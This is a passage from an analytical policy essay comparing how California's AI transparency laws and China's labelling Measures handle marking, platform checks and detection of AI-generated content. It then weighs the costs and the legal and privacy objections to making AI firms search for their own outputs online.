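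SB 942 also required firms to offer users the option of a visible label, but SB 1000 removed that requirement. Becker's main reason was that visible labels imply that unlabelled content is authentic, and the experiments on partial labelling of images support him. ForensicVB, a company that supported the bill, also cited reports that offenders label real child abuse material "AI-generated" so that investigators will give it less attention. But offenders can type those words themselves, so removing the option from AI products will not stop them.

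The California Initiative for Technology & Democracy otherwise welcomed the bill but objected that a visible label is the easiest way for consumers to learn where content came from. The dispute may matter less than it seems because the label was optional. People who wanted to deceive would not have chosen it, and honest users can still write "made with AI" in a caption.

### Privacy and penalties

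A firm may not collect or keep personal information from the tool's users, or from the files they check, beyond what is strictly necessary to comply with the act. It may keep contact details if a user agrees to further contact. TechNet complained that these limits prevent firms from using operational data to improve their tools and leave them too dependent on user feedback.

The tool may reveal personal information about an item's creator only if the creator has expressly agreed, as an artist who wants credit might. The firm must first warn the creator that this information cannot be retracted from copies already in circulation. However, every mark contains a time and a unique identifier, which a firm with account records could match to a customer even though its public tool would not name the customer. California's marks therefore raise some of the same privacy concerns as the yellow dots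 on printed pages.

Disability Rights California warned that marks could harm people who cannot speak and use an AI voice, by making their own words look synthetic or revealing that they are disabled. Until 1 January 2029, SB 1000 exempts systems designed mainly as assistive technology, and a firm that falsely claims the exemption faces a penalty of $50,000 a day. After that, marks must indicate whether the system is assistive technology, which seems likely to reveal users' disabilities, as the group feared.

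The ordinary penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation for generating firms, large platforms and camera makers. The Attorney General, a city attorney or a county counsel can sue, and can recover legal costs if they win. A firm that offered no tool for a year could owe about $1.8 million. That could ruin a start-up, but it is far below the EU's maximum for a large company, which rises with turnover. SB 1000 (reproduced in CalMatters, 2026) ends any suit filed under the old version of the law over conduct that the new version allows, such as not offering a visible label in August.

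### When a licensee removes the marks

A firm that licenses its system to others can mark its own outputs perfectly while a licensee switches the marking off. SB 942 required the firm to revoke the licence within 96 hours of learning of this. SB 1000 has a longer procedure:

1. When it grants the licence, the firm tells the licensee about its obligations under the act.
2. If the firm knows that an identifiable licensee has modified the system so that it no longer complies, it has 72 hours to end the licence or send a notice.
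3. A licensee that receives a notice has 96 hours to fix the system or stop using it and offering it to others, including any copies. It must report to the firm which of these it did.
4. If the licensee does not report, or reports that it did neither, the firm must inform the Attorney General.

If a firm learned of the change at noon on a Monday and took all the time allowed, it would send the notice at noon on Thursday, and the licensee would have until noon the next Monday. The act sets no deadline for the firm's report to the Attorney General.

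The choice between ending the licence and sending a notice followed a dispute over open-source software. GitHub, Hugging Face, Mozilla and Black Forest Labs argued that compulsory revocation conflicts with open-source licences, which are meant to be irrevocable. They preferred the EU code's approach of giving advice in the documentation. Kühn (2026) replied for the Software Freedom Conservancy that the AI systems in question are not really open source, and that GitHub had misunderstood how such licences work. WITNESS noted that the GPL, a common open-source licence, ends when a user violates its terms. It wanted to keep compulsory revocation because it saw no other way to stop a licensee from running an unmarked system indefinitely.

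Four days after WITNESS wrote, the Assembly amended the bill to allow a notice instead. This was a reasonable compromise, because a firm that has granted an irrevocable licence can now comply, and a licensee that ignores the notice faces the $5,000 penalty. However, the act does not expressly count each day as a separate violation for licensees.

SB 1000 expressly does not require a firm to "monitor, investigate, or otherwise inquire into" what a licensee does with the system, although TechNet objected in June, before this amendment, that the bill made developers police their customers. A firm has to act only when it knows of a breach and can identify the licensee, so the requirement largely doesn't cover anonymous downloads. It also gives firms a reason not to look for breaches, since learning of one can oblige them to act.

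The duty therefore covers other companies' copies of the system, but not the pictures those copies produce. If a licensee's customer posts an unmarked picture of a flood, the firm does not have to find it, label it or have it removed.

### Platforms, hosting sites and cameras

From 1 January 2027, large platforms will have to look for provenance data in the content they distribute. The rule covers social networks, file-sharing sites, search engines and mass-messaging services with more than two million monthly users. They must show users whether the data identifies an item as AI-generated or as captured by a camera, and let users inspect the details. They may not knowingly remove the data, and AB 2713 extended this ban to files people download from the platform. GovBuddy's *AB 2713* (2026) contains the final text.

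This comes close to a duty to label where found, but the platform only has to display marks that have survived. Unlike India's rules, the act does not make platforms ask uploaders whether content is synthetic or check their answers. AB 2713 also confirms that platforms can ignore data that does not work with widely adopted specifications from an established standards body. SB 1000 has a similar but not identical test for firms, whose marks must work with "widely recognized industry standards". A watermark that several companies share might therefore meet SB 1000's requirement without any platform having to read it.

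From January 2027, California will also bar sites that offer models for download from knowingly distributing systems that don't comply with the act, according to AGORA's *California AB 853 (California AI Transparency Act)* (2025). The rule applies even to sites that offer only model weights, so it may cover open-weight models that Article 50 of the EU's AI Act leaves out. But sites will find it hard to judge whether weights comply if separate software adds the mark.

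From 1 January 2028, makers of cameras, phones and voice recorders must include a feature, on by default, that marks genuine recordings. The rule applies only to new devices, so unsigned photographs from older phones will remain common for years. The 2026 amendments changed some definitions but otherwise left these duties on camera makers and hosting sites unchanged.

### Other states and federal law

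Washington's legislature has adopted HB 1170, which mirrors California's 2024 act and keeps the visible-label option, according to the Senate Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection Committee's *California AI Transparency Act* (2026). A firm that serves both states may therefore have to build a visible-label option even though California no longer requires one.

Federal law can override state law. In August 2025 a federal judge struck down California's AB 2655, which required large platforms to remove or label certain election deepfakes, because it conflicted with Section 230. Platforms could make the same argument against their 2027 duties, though displaying data already attached to a file is a smaller burden than judging which videos are deceptive. Section 230 is less of a threat to the duties on generating firms, because those duties concern content made by the firm's own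 system. Constitutional limits on forced disclosure are a separate risk.

In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. A presidential order cannot cancel a state statute, but a national marking standard passed by Congress could displace California's rules on both marks and tools, depending on its wording.

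## China's rules: generating firms mark and platforms check

Since 1 September 2025, Chinese platforms have had to look for marks and label what they find. Gao and colleagues reviewed the rules around that time and found that China was the only country with nationwide rules requiring labels on every kind of AI content shared publicly online. California's large platforms will have to look for marks from January 2027.

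The Chinese rules are in two documents. AGORA's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025) contains an English translation of the main one. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, issued the Measures with three other authorities in March 2025. They build on labelling requirements from the CAC's 2022 rules on "deep synthesis". The other document, mandatory national standard GB 45438-2025, sets out details such as the size of a label. Geopolitechs' *China's mandatory national standards on AI generated content labeling* contains a full translation.

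### What the generating firm adds

A generating firm must add hidden metadata and, if its service could confuse or mislead the public, a label that people can see or hear. The standard's examples of such services cover most popular kinds, including chatbots, voice cloning, face swapping, and image and music generators. A written label normally has to mention AI and say that the content is "generated" or "synthesised".

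The label on an image goes at the edge or in a corner, and its characters must be at least 5% as tall as the image's shortest side. A video needs a label of the same relative size for at least its first two seconds. Text can carry a small raised "AI", and audio can use the Morse code for "AI" (short-long, short-short) instead of a spoken notice. Files that users download or export must contain the label too.

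The metadata contains a label marking the content as AI-generated, the firm's name or code, and a unique number that the firm assigns to the item. The format is public, so a platform can read the metadata without a secret key or a detector from the firm. The standard reserves a field where the firm may store a signature but does not require one. Without a signature, someone could replace the firm's name with a competitor's and leave no trace in the metadata.

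The Measures encourage watermarks but do not require them. In official answers reproduced in Geopolitechs' *China's new rule requiring tech companies to label AI-generated content*, the CAC said that watermarks in multimedia files and hidden marks in text were still technically difficult or could raise companies' costs. China's method is cheaper than the EU code's combination of metadata and a watermark, but it gives platforms more work when the metadata is lost.

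### One video, with and without its metadata

Suppose the woman with the picture of the flooded station uses a Chinese app to make a ten-second video of the flood. The video is 1,080 pixels wide and 1,920 high, so the app company must add a label with characters at least 54 pixels high. The company also writes the metadata into the file.

She uploads the file to a social network. She must declare that the video is AI-generated and use the platform's labelling function. As a private person, she would have no such duty under the EU's AI Act. The platform must check the metadata, which confirms that the video is AI-generated. It then displays a notice beside the video and adds its own name and reference number to the metadata.

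If a viewer downloads the video and posts it on another network, the second platform's name replaces the first platform's. Yu Yonghe, who heads the CAC's technology bureau, explains in Geopolitechs' *CAC Tech Bureau Head on China's AI-Generated Content Labeling Rules* that keeping only the latest platform reduces the cost of sending and storing the data. The file still identifies the app company, but it no longer lists every platform that carried the video.

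Now suppose she plays the video on her phone, records the screen and uploads the recording, which has no AI metadata. The app company has already met its obligations. The platform's duties depend on what she declares and what the platform detects.

| What the platform finds | Notice beside the video | Value recorded in the metadata |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata identifying the video as AI-generated | It is AI-generated | 1 |
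| No such metadata, but the uploader declares it | It may be AI-generated | 2 |
| Neither, but a visible label or other traces of AI | It is suspected to be AI-generated | 3 |
| None of these | No notice | None |

If a user declares that her video is AI-generated, viewers learn only that it *may* be, even though she knows that it is. This caution is reasonable because the platform cannot confirm her declaration, and a politician's supporters might declare an embarrassing but genuine recording to be AI-generated.

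If she declares nothing but the app company's label is still visible in the recording, the platform should treat the video as suspected AI-generated content. It cannot be certain, since anyone can type "AI-generated" on a real video. If she also cuts the first two seconds, the label may disappear, and the platform would need forensic detection to identify the video as AI-generated. Cutting those seconds to deceive people would probably break Article 10, which bans maliciously deleting, altering, forging or concealing labels and supplying tools for doing so. The Measures do not define "maliciously", so it is unclear whether the ban covers someone who trims the video only to shorten it.

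The third outcome applies only if the platform detects something. Yu writes that the rules do not require platforms to detect AI content, because platforms' technical abilities vary. A platform that checks the metadata and reminds users to declare therefore seems to comply even if it misses the woman's undeclared recording. India goes further and requires large platforms to verify declarations with technical measures. Some Chinese platforms do more than the rules require. Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, looks for AI content that creators have not declared, according to Caixin Global's *China enforces AI content labeling rules to curb misuse* (2025).

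China requires the generating firm to mark its outputs and makes the platform mainly responsible for labeling the ones it finds, with help from the firm's built-in label and the uploader's declaration. It does not require anyone to supply a public detector. The open metadata format partly makes up for this, but only while the metadata survives. Platforms check what people upload to them, but no one has to search the rest of the internet for a firm's outputs, and the generating firm does not have to look for them anywhere.

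Before listing an app, app stores must ask its developer whether the app generates content and, if it does, check its labelling materials. A store could reject the app behind the station video for having no labels, but the Measures do not make the store responsible for individual videos.

### Getting content without a visible label

Article 9 lets a generating firm supply content without a visible label if the user asks for it and the user agreement makes clear that the user is responsible for labelling and using the content properly. For example, a film company might want an AI-generated background without "AI-generated" in the corner. The file must still contain the metadata. According to the CAC's answers, the user must also declare the content and label it before publishing it.

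The firm must keep logs of such requests for at least six months. The Chinese text of Article 9, which Geopolitechs reproduces, requires the logs to include information about the recipient, but the translation in AGORA's collection omits this detail. The logs are most useful when someone misuses the content soon after receiving it. If a user received an unlabelled video in January and published it in August, the firm might already have deleted the record.

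This exception is sensible for professionals, but it also lets people who want to deceive others get a file with no visible label. The remaining safeguards are metadata, which a screen recording would remove, and a record of who asked for the file.

### Tracing content to a speaker

The CAC wants labels to help people recognise false information at a reasonable cost to companies. It also wants the labels to show what is AI-generated, who generated it and where it came from. Geopolitechs describes incidents from before the rules took effect. After an earthquake in Tibet in January 2025, many people shared an AI-generated image of a child trapped under rubble. Fake videos using the voice of Lei Jun, the head of the electronics company Xiaomi, received more than 120 million views.

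Zhang Linghan, a law professor who has advised Chinese regulators, writes in an article translated by Geopolitechs that labels help authorities evaluate and trace content. Tracing makes it easier to find fraudsters, but it could also expose people who use AI for satire or political criticism.

The required metadata identifies the firm, not the user. But the firm could match an item's unique number to a customer, as in California, and Chinese law already requires many online services to verify their users' identities. Under Article 12 of the Measures, firms must also share more labelling information to help prevent and combat crime. In the EU, the European Commission thinks marks should not involve processing information about the creator.

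On 10 March 2025, before the rules took effect, a man named Xu used an AI writing tool to invent a story that a celebrity had gambled away a fortune in Macau. Police announced the results of their investigation four days later, and Xu spent eight days in administrative detention. Police evidently found him without the new metadata. It could help them more when a video has passed through many accounts and the first upload is hard to identify, as long as nobody has removed the metadata.

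### Enforcement and its numbers

The published figures suggest that companies adopted labels quickly, but do not show what share of AI content on platforms is labelled. According to Yu, after about four months major generating services, including Doubao and DeepSeek, had labelled more than 150 billion items, and major platforms had added notices to more than 220 million. That is about one notice for every 680 labelled outputs, though most of those outputs were probably chatbot answers that nobody posted.

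A closer comparison is with the more than one billion labelled files that the services provided to users, which gives roughly one notice for every four or five files. This ratio is still not a success rate, because users don't upload every file, and some notices concern content from other services or content whose metadata was lost.

Yu also cites a survey of internet users one month after the rules took effect. About 76% had noticed more labels, and 60% thought the labels helped them identify AI content. The survey came from the secretariat of the national cybersecurity standards committee, which had issued guidance on applying the rules and so had an interest in a good result. The survey also measured opinions about labels, not their effect on people's judgement.

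In April 2026 the CAC acted against three ByteDance products for failing to label AI content effectively: the video editor Jianying (known abroad as CapCut), the character app Maoxiang and the AI generator Jimeng (Jiang, 2026, *China regulator flags AI labeling failures at ByteDance apps*). According to TechNode's *China penalizes AI platforms over failure to label AI-generated content* (2026), the CAC found breaches of the Cybersecurity Law, the rules on generative AI and the labelling rules. Reuters says the authorities issued warnings and penalties but gave no details. The Measures contain no fines of their own and refer to penalties in other laws, so it is hard to judge how strongly the case will deter other firms.

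The Measures do not appear to have changed since they took effect, but in May 2026 the CAC added a requirement for short videos. Uploaders must choose from six tags before they can publish:

- contains fictional or staged content;
- contains AI-generated content;
- contains marketing;
- reposted;
- personal opinion;
- no label needed.

The last tag is for recordings of real life, and viewers do not see it. Someone uploading an AI video can still choose this tag instead of declaring the video, but can no longer claim to have overlooked an optional setting.

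In June, state television journalists tried to post videos on the 12 platforms that had piloted the tags. 央视新闻's *六类标注必选其一 短视频溯源监管再加码* (2026) reports that ten required them to choose a tag, while JD.com and Baidu's Baijiahao let them publish without one. The journalists checked only whether platforms required a tag, not whether uploaders chose honestly or whether platforms caught those who did not.

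By July, platforms had corrected wrong or missing tags about 1.275 million times, removed 241,000 videos and acted against 21,000 accounts, according to 崔's (2026) Science and Technology Daily report, *短视频内容标注不规范*. These figures cover all the tags, and the cases the CAC publicised involved staged stories, such as actors posing as struggling delivery riders, rather than AI. China had 1.07 billion short-video users at the end of 2025 (张, 2026, *标签“亮身份” 治理“见实效*), so the corrections probably concern a small share of all uploads.

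Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026) reports larger numbers from a broader campaign. By September, authorities had removed more than 5.61 million items and acted against over 49,000 accounts and 2,400 websites and apps. But the campaign also targeted impersonation, vulgar content and harm to children. The CAC's notice, published in 新华网's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第二阶段工作* (2026), lists accounts whose AI videos gave classic novels lurid new plots. It does not mention missing labels in those cases, so the videos might have been penalized even if they had been labeled.

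香港中通社's *中國網信辦整治AI應用亂象 已查處賬號4.9萬餘個* (2026) links to a report of action against 13,421 accounts over false information without AI labels. This figure is more specific to labelling, but it still counts only false content. An audit like Indicator's, with known AI videos posted on each platform, would show more about how well the system works than any of these totals.

### Wrong suspicions and the burden on platforms

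Platforms under pressure from such campaigns have a reason to label too much, and most mistakes are likely to involve the "suspected" notice. Platforms use it only for uploads with neither AI metadata nor a declaration, and most of those uploads are genuine if the earlier checks work well.

Suppose a platform receives a million uploads, of which 200,000 are synthetic, and metadata and declarations identify 150,000 of the synthetic ones. The platform runs a forensic detector on the other 850,000 uploads, of which 50,000 are synthetic. If the detector correctly classifies 90% of synthetic content and 90% of genuine content, it will flag 45,000 synthetic uploads and 80,000 genuine ones. Only 36% of the "suspected" notices would be right.

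If metadata and declarations instead identified 190,000 of the synthetic uploads, only about 10% of the notices would be right. The Measures set no maximum error rate and no procedure for appealing against a wrong notice. They do ban harming other people through improper labelling, so someone whose genuine video was wrongly labelled might have grounds for complaint.

The notice's cautious wording helps only if viewers read it carefully. Someone scrolling quickly may treat "suspected AI" as "fake" and dismiss a genuine video.

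The CAC has tried to limit the burden on platforms by using simple metadata and leaving detection optional. Smaller platforms still have to read the metadata, build labelling tools and add information to the files. Local regulators have summoned some small and medium-sized platforms for failing to enforce the short-video tags, according to 崔's report. A lawyer quoted anonymously by Geopolitechs doubted whether metadata and watermarks resist tampering well enough, and whether platforms have reliable tools for identifying AI content. Such weaknesses would make it harder to assign blame for a missing notice, because the platform could say the metadata was lost and the generating firm could show that it had added some.

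Yu plans further work on watermarks, detection and ways for platforms to recognise one another's hidden labels, as well as guidance for AI agents and digital humans. Platforms would be able to classify more uploads as "confirmed" rather than "suspected" if watermarks were durable and platforms could read them.

### When the generating firm owns the platform

ByteDance owns both Jimeng, which generates videos, and Douyin, where people post them. It therefore has the duties of a generating firm when someone makes a video with Jimeng and those of a platform when someone uploads it to Douyin. It is common in China for one company to have both roles. The four chatbots that Xinhua names in its report on the campaign belong to ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu, all of which also run large platforms.

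A company that runs both a generator and a platform, as ByteDance does with Jimeng and Douyin, should find its own outputs easier to recognise. It could add a private watermark in Jimeng and read it in Douyin without revealing the key to anyone else. It could also compare uploads with a log of its outputs, although the privacy and storage problems would remain. The Measures require neither, so if Jimeng left the metadata out of a video, Douyin could lawfully treat it like a file from an unknown source and rely on the uploader's declaration.

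The regulator's argument about cost is much weaker for these companies than for a small website. A rule could require any company that both generates content and runs a platform to recognise its own unaltered outputs there, since it cannot blame another firm for missing information. Google and Meta's failures in the Indicator audit suggest that owning both the generator and the platform does not ensure this. A company would still need other firms' cooperation to recognise videos made with their tools, and it might prefer a private watermark that works only on its own platform to a shared one that also helps its competitors.

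## A duty to search for outputs wherever they surface

The EU, California and China all require firms to mark the outputs they generate, but none requires them to look for those outputs afterwards. Under a stronger rule, the app company in the flooded station example would have to find the picture on the social network and the copies on other sites, and make sure each one carried a label, before anyone asked.

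No legislature appears to have considered this rule in full. Even Knott and his co-authors would have platforms do the scanning. But the rule is a natural reading of the claim that AI firms should be responsible for detecting their own outputs, and there is a serious argument for it.

### Why a tool on request may not be enough

A detector helps only people who are already suspicious. Anyone can put a picture into Google's Gemini chatbot and ask whether AI made it, as the EBU notes, but someone who believes the picture is real has no reason to ask. Suppose one viewer in 10,000 checks. A picture with a million viewers would get about 100 checks, while one that circulates among 2,000 people in a town would have an 82% chance of getting none.

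The person a fake harms may not know that it exists, or may find out too late. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-492/23* (2025) concerns a woman whose photographs and phone number a stranger used without her consent in a false advertisement for sexual services. The Romanian marketplace Russmedia removed the advertisement within an hour of her complaint, but other websites had already copied it. AI played no part in this case, but if a generator had made the photographs, a firm that could find every copy could have warned all the sites at once.

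Firms could also notify platforms in bulk. A list of 50,000 posts that contain a firm's watermark would be more useful to a platform than 50,000 complaints from users who think something looks artificial.

### What the firm would need

The firm would first need access. Social networks show much of their content only to logged-in users and restrict automated copying, so a firm could not examine everything without the platforms' consent or a law that made consent unnecessary. Private messages are harder to reach. If a messaging service uses end-to-end encryption, even the service can't read them, and a detector would have to run on the sender's or recipient's phone. Apple once planned to scan photographs on users' devices for child abuse material before they reached its cloud storage, and privacy advocates objected strongly.

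The firm would also need help to add the label, because it can't edit pages it doesn't own. The preamble to the EU's Digital Services Act (Council of the European Union, 2022) recommends directing orders about illegal content to whichever provider has the "technical and operational ability" to act on it. For a post on a social network, that provider is normally the network.

The cost depends on the number of uploads and the price of each check. The estimate below is for one firm searching one large platform, and all its inputs are assumptions.

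| Task | Assumptions | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Checking images | 1 billion a day, each taking 0.01 seconds on a processor that costs $2 an hour | $2 million |
| Checking videos | 100 million a day, with 30 frames checked in each | $6 million |
| Copying the files to the firm | 1 million gigabytes a day at $0.02 per gigabyte | $7 million |
| Handling appeals | A wrong label on 0.1% of uploads; one in ten leads to an appeal that takes five minutes at $20 an hour | $67 million |

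Mistakes are a bigger obstacle than computing. Checking a million images costs less than $6, but appeals against false positives cost far more. If the false positive rate were one in a million, appeals would cost only about $67,000 a year, and the total annual cost would fall from $82 million to about $15 million.

The cost barely depends on how many outputs the firm has produced, because it must search the same billion images whether its system made ten of them or ten million. A start-up with revenue of $2 million a year could not pay for the computing on even one platform. If 100 firms each ran their own search, they would spend a total of about $1.5 billion a year checking and copying the same files. If the platform ran all 100 detectors, the files would not need to be copied and the total would fall to about $800 million. A public signpost in each marked file, one of the options in the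 EU code, would reduce it much further.

### Searches that companies already run

OpenAI came fairly close to having the necessary technology. *Creating with Sora safely* (2026) describes internal image and audio search tools that could trace videos back to the company's Sora generator "with high accuracy". These tools identified videos OpenAI already had, which is easier than finding them on the internet. Sora also showed people every video that used their registered likeness, including other users' unpublished drafts, without requiring them to suspect anything first. However, this feature worked only inside OpenAI's app, which closed in April 2026.

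The public had much weaker tools. *AI Fools Itself* (Chomnalez and Marchl, 2026) reports a test by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources. Three leading chatbots, including OpenAI's own ChatGPT, failed to recognise unwatermarked Sora videos in 78% to 95% of prompts. A firm's ability to trace its outputs therefore does little for viewers unless the firm connects it to something they use.

Companies share fingerprints most actively to combat child sexual abuse. Lantern, a programme run by an industry group called the Tech Coalition, lets companies warn one another about offenders and their material. Participants had shared nearly 300,000 fingerprints by December 2023, according to Global Child Exploitation Policy's *Minimum Child Safety Measures for Online Platforms*. The Tech Coalition has announced plans to use Lantern to share information about AI-generated abuse material.

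A similar list of ordinary AI outputs would be much longer. Google has watermarked more than 100 billion images and videos, according to maxrave.dev's *OpenAI adds SynthID watermarking and previews a public image verification tool*. At 32 bytes each, their fingerprints would take up only 3.2 terabytes, which fits on one hard drive. Matching is the difficult part, because unrelated pictures will match an entry by chance more often as the list grows.

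### The EU's ban on general monitoring

Article 8 of the DSA, which Eduverse's *Liability exemptions and no general monitoring* reproduces, forbids imposing a "general obligation to monitor" on companies that transmit or store other people's information. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment in Case C-360/10* (2012) sets out the reasons for the older rule that Article 8 continues. SABAM, a Belgian society that manages copyrights, asked a court to make the social network Netlog stop users from sharing the music and films of SABAM's members, with a penalty of €1,000 for each day of delay. To comply, Netlog would have had to filter all its users' files, indefinitely and at its own expense.

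The judges gave three reasons why a national court could not order this. A complicated, permanent filter would seriously interfere with Netlog's freedom to run its business. It would process personal data about every user. It might also block lawful content by failing to distinguish lawful uses from unlawful ones.

The first two reasons apply to a search for AI outputs as they did to a search for music. The third is weaker because a label leaves the content online, although a wrong label can still discredit it.

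Article 8 of the DSA protects intermediaries, and the app company is not acting as one when it generates a picture. A duty on the company to search other people's sites might therefore fall outside the article's wording. But the company could perform the duty only if platforms let it examine everything their users post. A law that forced platforms to allow this would impose, through an outside firm, monitoring that it could not require of the platforms themselves. The DSA's preamble rules out general monitoring obligations in practice as well as in law, so a court would probably object.

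The ban still allows monitoring in a specific case, such as an order to remove one illegal video. A platform can also search voluntarily without losing its protection from liability, if it acts diligently and keeps errors as low as possible.

In its *Russmedia* judgment of December 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union went further, holding that a marketplace must identify advertisements containing sensitive personal data before it publishes them. The marketplace must check that the advertiser is the person described or has that person's explicit consent, and must try to prevent other sites from copying the advertisements unlawfully. According to EU Law Analysis' *Image rights and false claims* (2025), the judges did not regard these duties as general monitoring, but their reasoning relied on the sensitivity of the data. The ruling could well cover an advertisement with a sexual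 deepfake of a real woman, but it would not cover a picture of a flooded station.

### Reporting without searching in the US

American law takes a similar approach to images of child sexual abuse, which are illegal even to possess. Section 2258A of the federal criminal code (U.S. Code, *Reporting requirements of providers*, 2022) requires an online service with actual knowledge of an apparent offence to report it to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), which makes the reports available to the police. But the section does not require the service to monitor users or to "affirmatively search, screen, or scan" for such material. Congress has since raised the maximum fine to $1 million for a large service that repeatedly fails to report. It has not changed the rule on searching since 2018, judging by the list of amendments in Counsel Stack's *Reporting requirements of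 providers*.

One reason for the rule is in its heading, "Protection of privacy". The Congressional Research Service's *The Fourth Amendment and the Internet* (2022) explains a constitutional reason not to compel companies to search. The Fourth Amendment prohibits unreasonable searches by the government, and courts often exclude evidence from such searches. It does not normally apply to a company that searches on its own initiative. If Congress ordered the company to search, a court could treat the company as an agent of the government, and a defendant could then try to have the images excluded from his trial.

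The Fourth Amendment can apply to a private search that the government strongly encouraged, even if it did not order it. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the Supreme Court applied the amendment to drug tests that federal rules encouraged but did not require railways to carry out. Several federal appeals courts have held that a company does not become a government agent by scanning voluntarily. Mondaq's *Second Circuit Clarifies That Independent Actions Taken By ECSPs To Rout Out* describes a case in which a federal appeals court allowed evidence found by the messaging service Kik, even though the court considered NCMEC a governmental body. Courts disagree about whether police need a warrant to view flagged files that no company employee has looked at. In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), an appeals court ruled that police should have had one before viewing email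 attachments flagged by Google's software. Three other appeals courts have allowed police to view such files without a warrant.

Searching public posts for AI content would largely avoid this problem, because people can expect little privacy in what they publish and a label is not evidence in a criminal trial. The problem would return if a firm had to open private messages or pass its findings to the police.

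The comparison still puts the burden of proof on supporters of a duty to search. If Congress does not compel companies to look for some of the worst material online, it is hard to see why it should compel them to look for harmless synthetic images. Supporters can reply that companies look for abuse material anyway. Google's automated systems found 99.57% of the content it reported to NCMEC in the second half of 2025 (Brooks, 2026, *Expanding our AI tools and partnerships to combat CSAM*). AI firms have much less reason to look for their harmless outputs, so a voluntary system would probably achieve less.

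### Privacy

Searching would reveal more about users than marking does. The app company knows which customer made the station picture. If it also finds the picture on an anonymous account, it can work out who runs the account. It could identify a satirist or whistleblower as easily as a fraudster, and a government could demand the results. Sora's visible watermarks often included the creator's name, which removes anonymity even without a search.

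A firm could reduce this risk by searching for a mark that identifies only the company. But it could recognise copies that have lost their marks only by keeping a log of its outputs. A duty to search would therefore give firms a reason to store their customers' outputs for as long as copies might circulate, even though data protection law pushes them to delete that data.

People who have never used the firm's system would also lose some privacy. Most of the files the firm examined would be other people's photographs, which an AI developer might be tempted to keep as training data. Today, a person who uses a detector at least chooses which file to upload. The best solution is to run the detector inside the platform, so that no photograph leaves it and the firm learns nothing about who posted what.

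The check could also run on the viewer's own device, as the European Commission would ideally like. A phone could then warn its owner about a synthetic picture, even in an encrypted chat, without telling anyone else. This would avoid surveillance and serve the main purpose of a search, which is to help people who suspect nothing. But it would be less secure, because attackers can study a detector on every phone much more easily than one on a company's server.

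### Wrongful accusation

At the false positive rate in the cost estimate, the search would put about 1.1 million wrong labels a day on a single platform. A photographer who had recorded a real flood might learn of the label only after people had stopped believing her.

Searching also makes forged watermarks more damaging. Suppose a politician's aide adds an AI firm's watermark to a genuine recording of the politician taking a bribe. At present, this misleads only people who run the recording through the firm's detector. If the firm had to search for its outputs, it would find the recording wherever it appeared and wrongly label it as AI-generated on every site within hours.

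A firm could compare each hit with its log before notifying anyone, and a platform could word the notice cautiously and offer a quick appeal. Checking the log would expose many forgeries, but relying on one brings back the privacy problem. Cautious wording might help less than lawyers hope, because people in the labelling experiments tended to treat a label about origin as a judgement about truth.

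### Free speech and compelled labels

In the US, the First Amendment limits the government's power to compel speech as well as to silence it. Courts are most tolerant of compulsory disclosures in advertising. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the Supreme Court let Ohio discipline a lawyer whose advertisement promised that clients would owe no fees if they lost, but did not mention that they might owe litigation costs. Under that ruling, a state can require advertisers to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about their own services if the requirement is reasonably related to preventing deception and is not unduly burdensome.

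Courts review other disclosure rules more strictly. In *Riley v. National Federation of the Blind* (1988), the Court struck down a rule that professional fundraisers must tell potential donors what share of past donations had reached the charities. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), it ruled against California's compulsory notices in pregnancy centres, partly because one notice advertised abortions, which the centres opposed and did not provide. *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995) protects anonymous political leaflets, which could matter for any label that names an author.

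*Zauderer* offers the best defence of a duty to notify, because a firm that tells a platform "our system made this" is stating a fact about its own product. Opponents would answer that the notice is not advertising, and that courts should hesitate after *NIFLA* to extend *Zauderer*'s lenient test. A duty to label outputs where they are found is harder to defend, because it attaches the government's message to someone else's post. In *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024), a federal judge blocked most of a California law on election deepfakes, partly because the required label would have filled the screen of a parody video. A platform that had to display the label could also cite *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which the Supreme Court treated a platform's choices about its feed as expression.

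Supporters can reply that a small, neutral notice beside a post does not change the post itself. That should help their case, but courts may still ask why the state needs a notice on satire or obvious fiction. A law could avoid much of this difficulty by requiring the firm to notify the platform and letting the platform decide whether to display a label, but then there would be no guarantee that viewers see one.

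### Narrower duties

The duty to search could begin only after someone reports a particular item. If a journalist reported the station picture, the app company would confirm that its system had made it and give the picture's fingerprint to platforms, which would look for copies. This is closer to the specific monitoring that EU law permits than to a general search, and it takes little work because the platforms look for one picture. One suspicious viewer's report could also help everyone who sees the picture later. This approach works best for content that spreads widely. In the example of the town with 2,000 viewers, probably nobody would make a report, and a fraudster's phone call leaves no post to report.

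Such notices would need some legal effect. Under the DSA, a platform that learns of illegal content must act quickly or risk liability, but content is not illegal just because AI generated it. A European platform could therefore ignore an accurate notice about the station picture. Lawmakers would have to require platforms to respond, perhaps by displaying the firm's confirmation.

Searching only public content would avoid most of the problems with private messages and encryption. The DSA's preamble already makes a workable distinction, excluding email and private messaging from the rules for online platforms but including public groups and open channels. However, there would be just as many public posts to check, and the search would miss the many frauds that take place in family chats and direct messages.

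A search limited to severe harms has the strongest justification, and companies have the most experience with it. Google now uses classifiers to tag likely AI-generated images in its reports of child abuse material, whichever company's system made them. Brooks reports that Google tagged about 50,000 files in 30 days, or 6% of those it analysed. The tags help investigators prioritise children who may be in immediate danger. Google looks for abuse first and then for AI origin, so it is not searching for one firm's outputs. A firm whose system generates images could help by checking its log when investigators ask whether that system made a particular image.

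This approach would be harder to extend to fraud or defamation. Investigators can usually recognise an abuse image from the image itself, whereas a cloned voice may be used by a fraudster or by a patient who has lost the ability to speak. Park (2025) raises a similar concern about the Cooper Davis Act, an American bill that would make services report drug offences. Those offences depend heavily on context, and the bill would encourage large automated searches by penalising services that deliberately avoid finding out about them.

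The remaining option is for platforms to search their own uploads with detectors from the generating firms. YouTube's Content ID already does this for copyright, comparing uploads with reference files from music and film companies. The platform has the uploaded files and can add the label, and it doesn't have to tell the generating firm who posted what. Platforms in China already have to check uploads for metadata, and those in California will have to look for it from January 2027.

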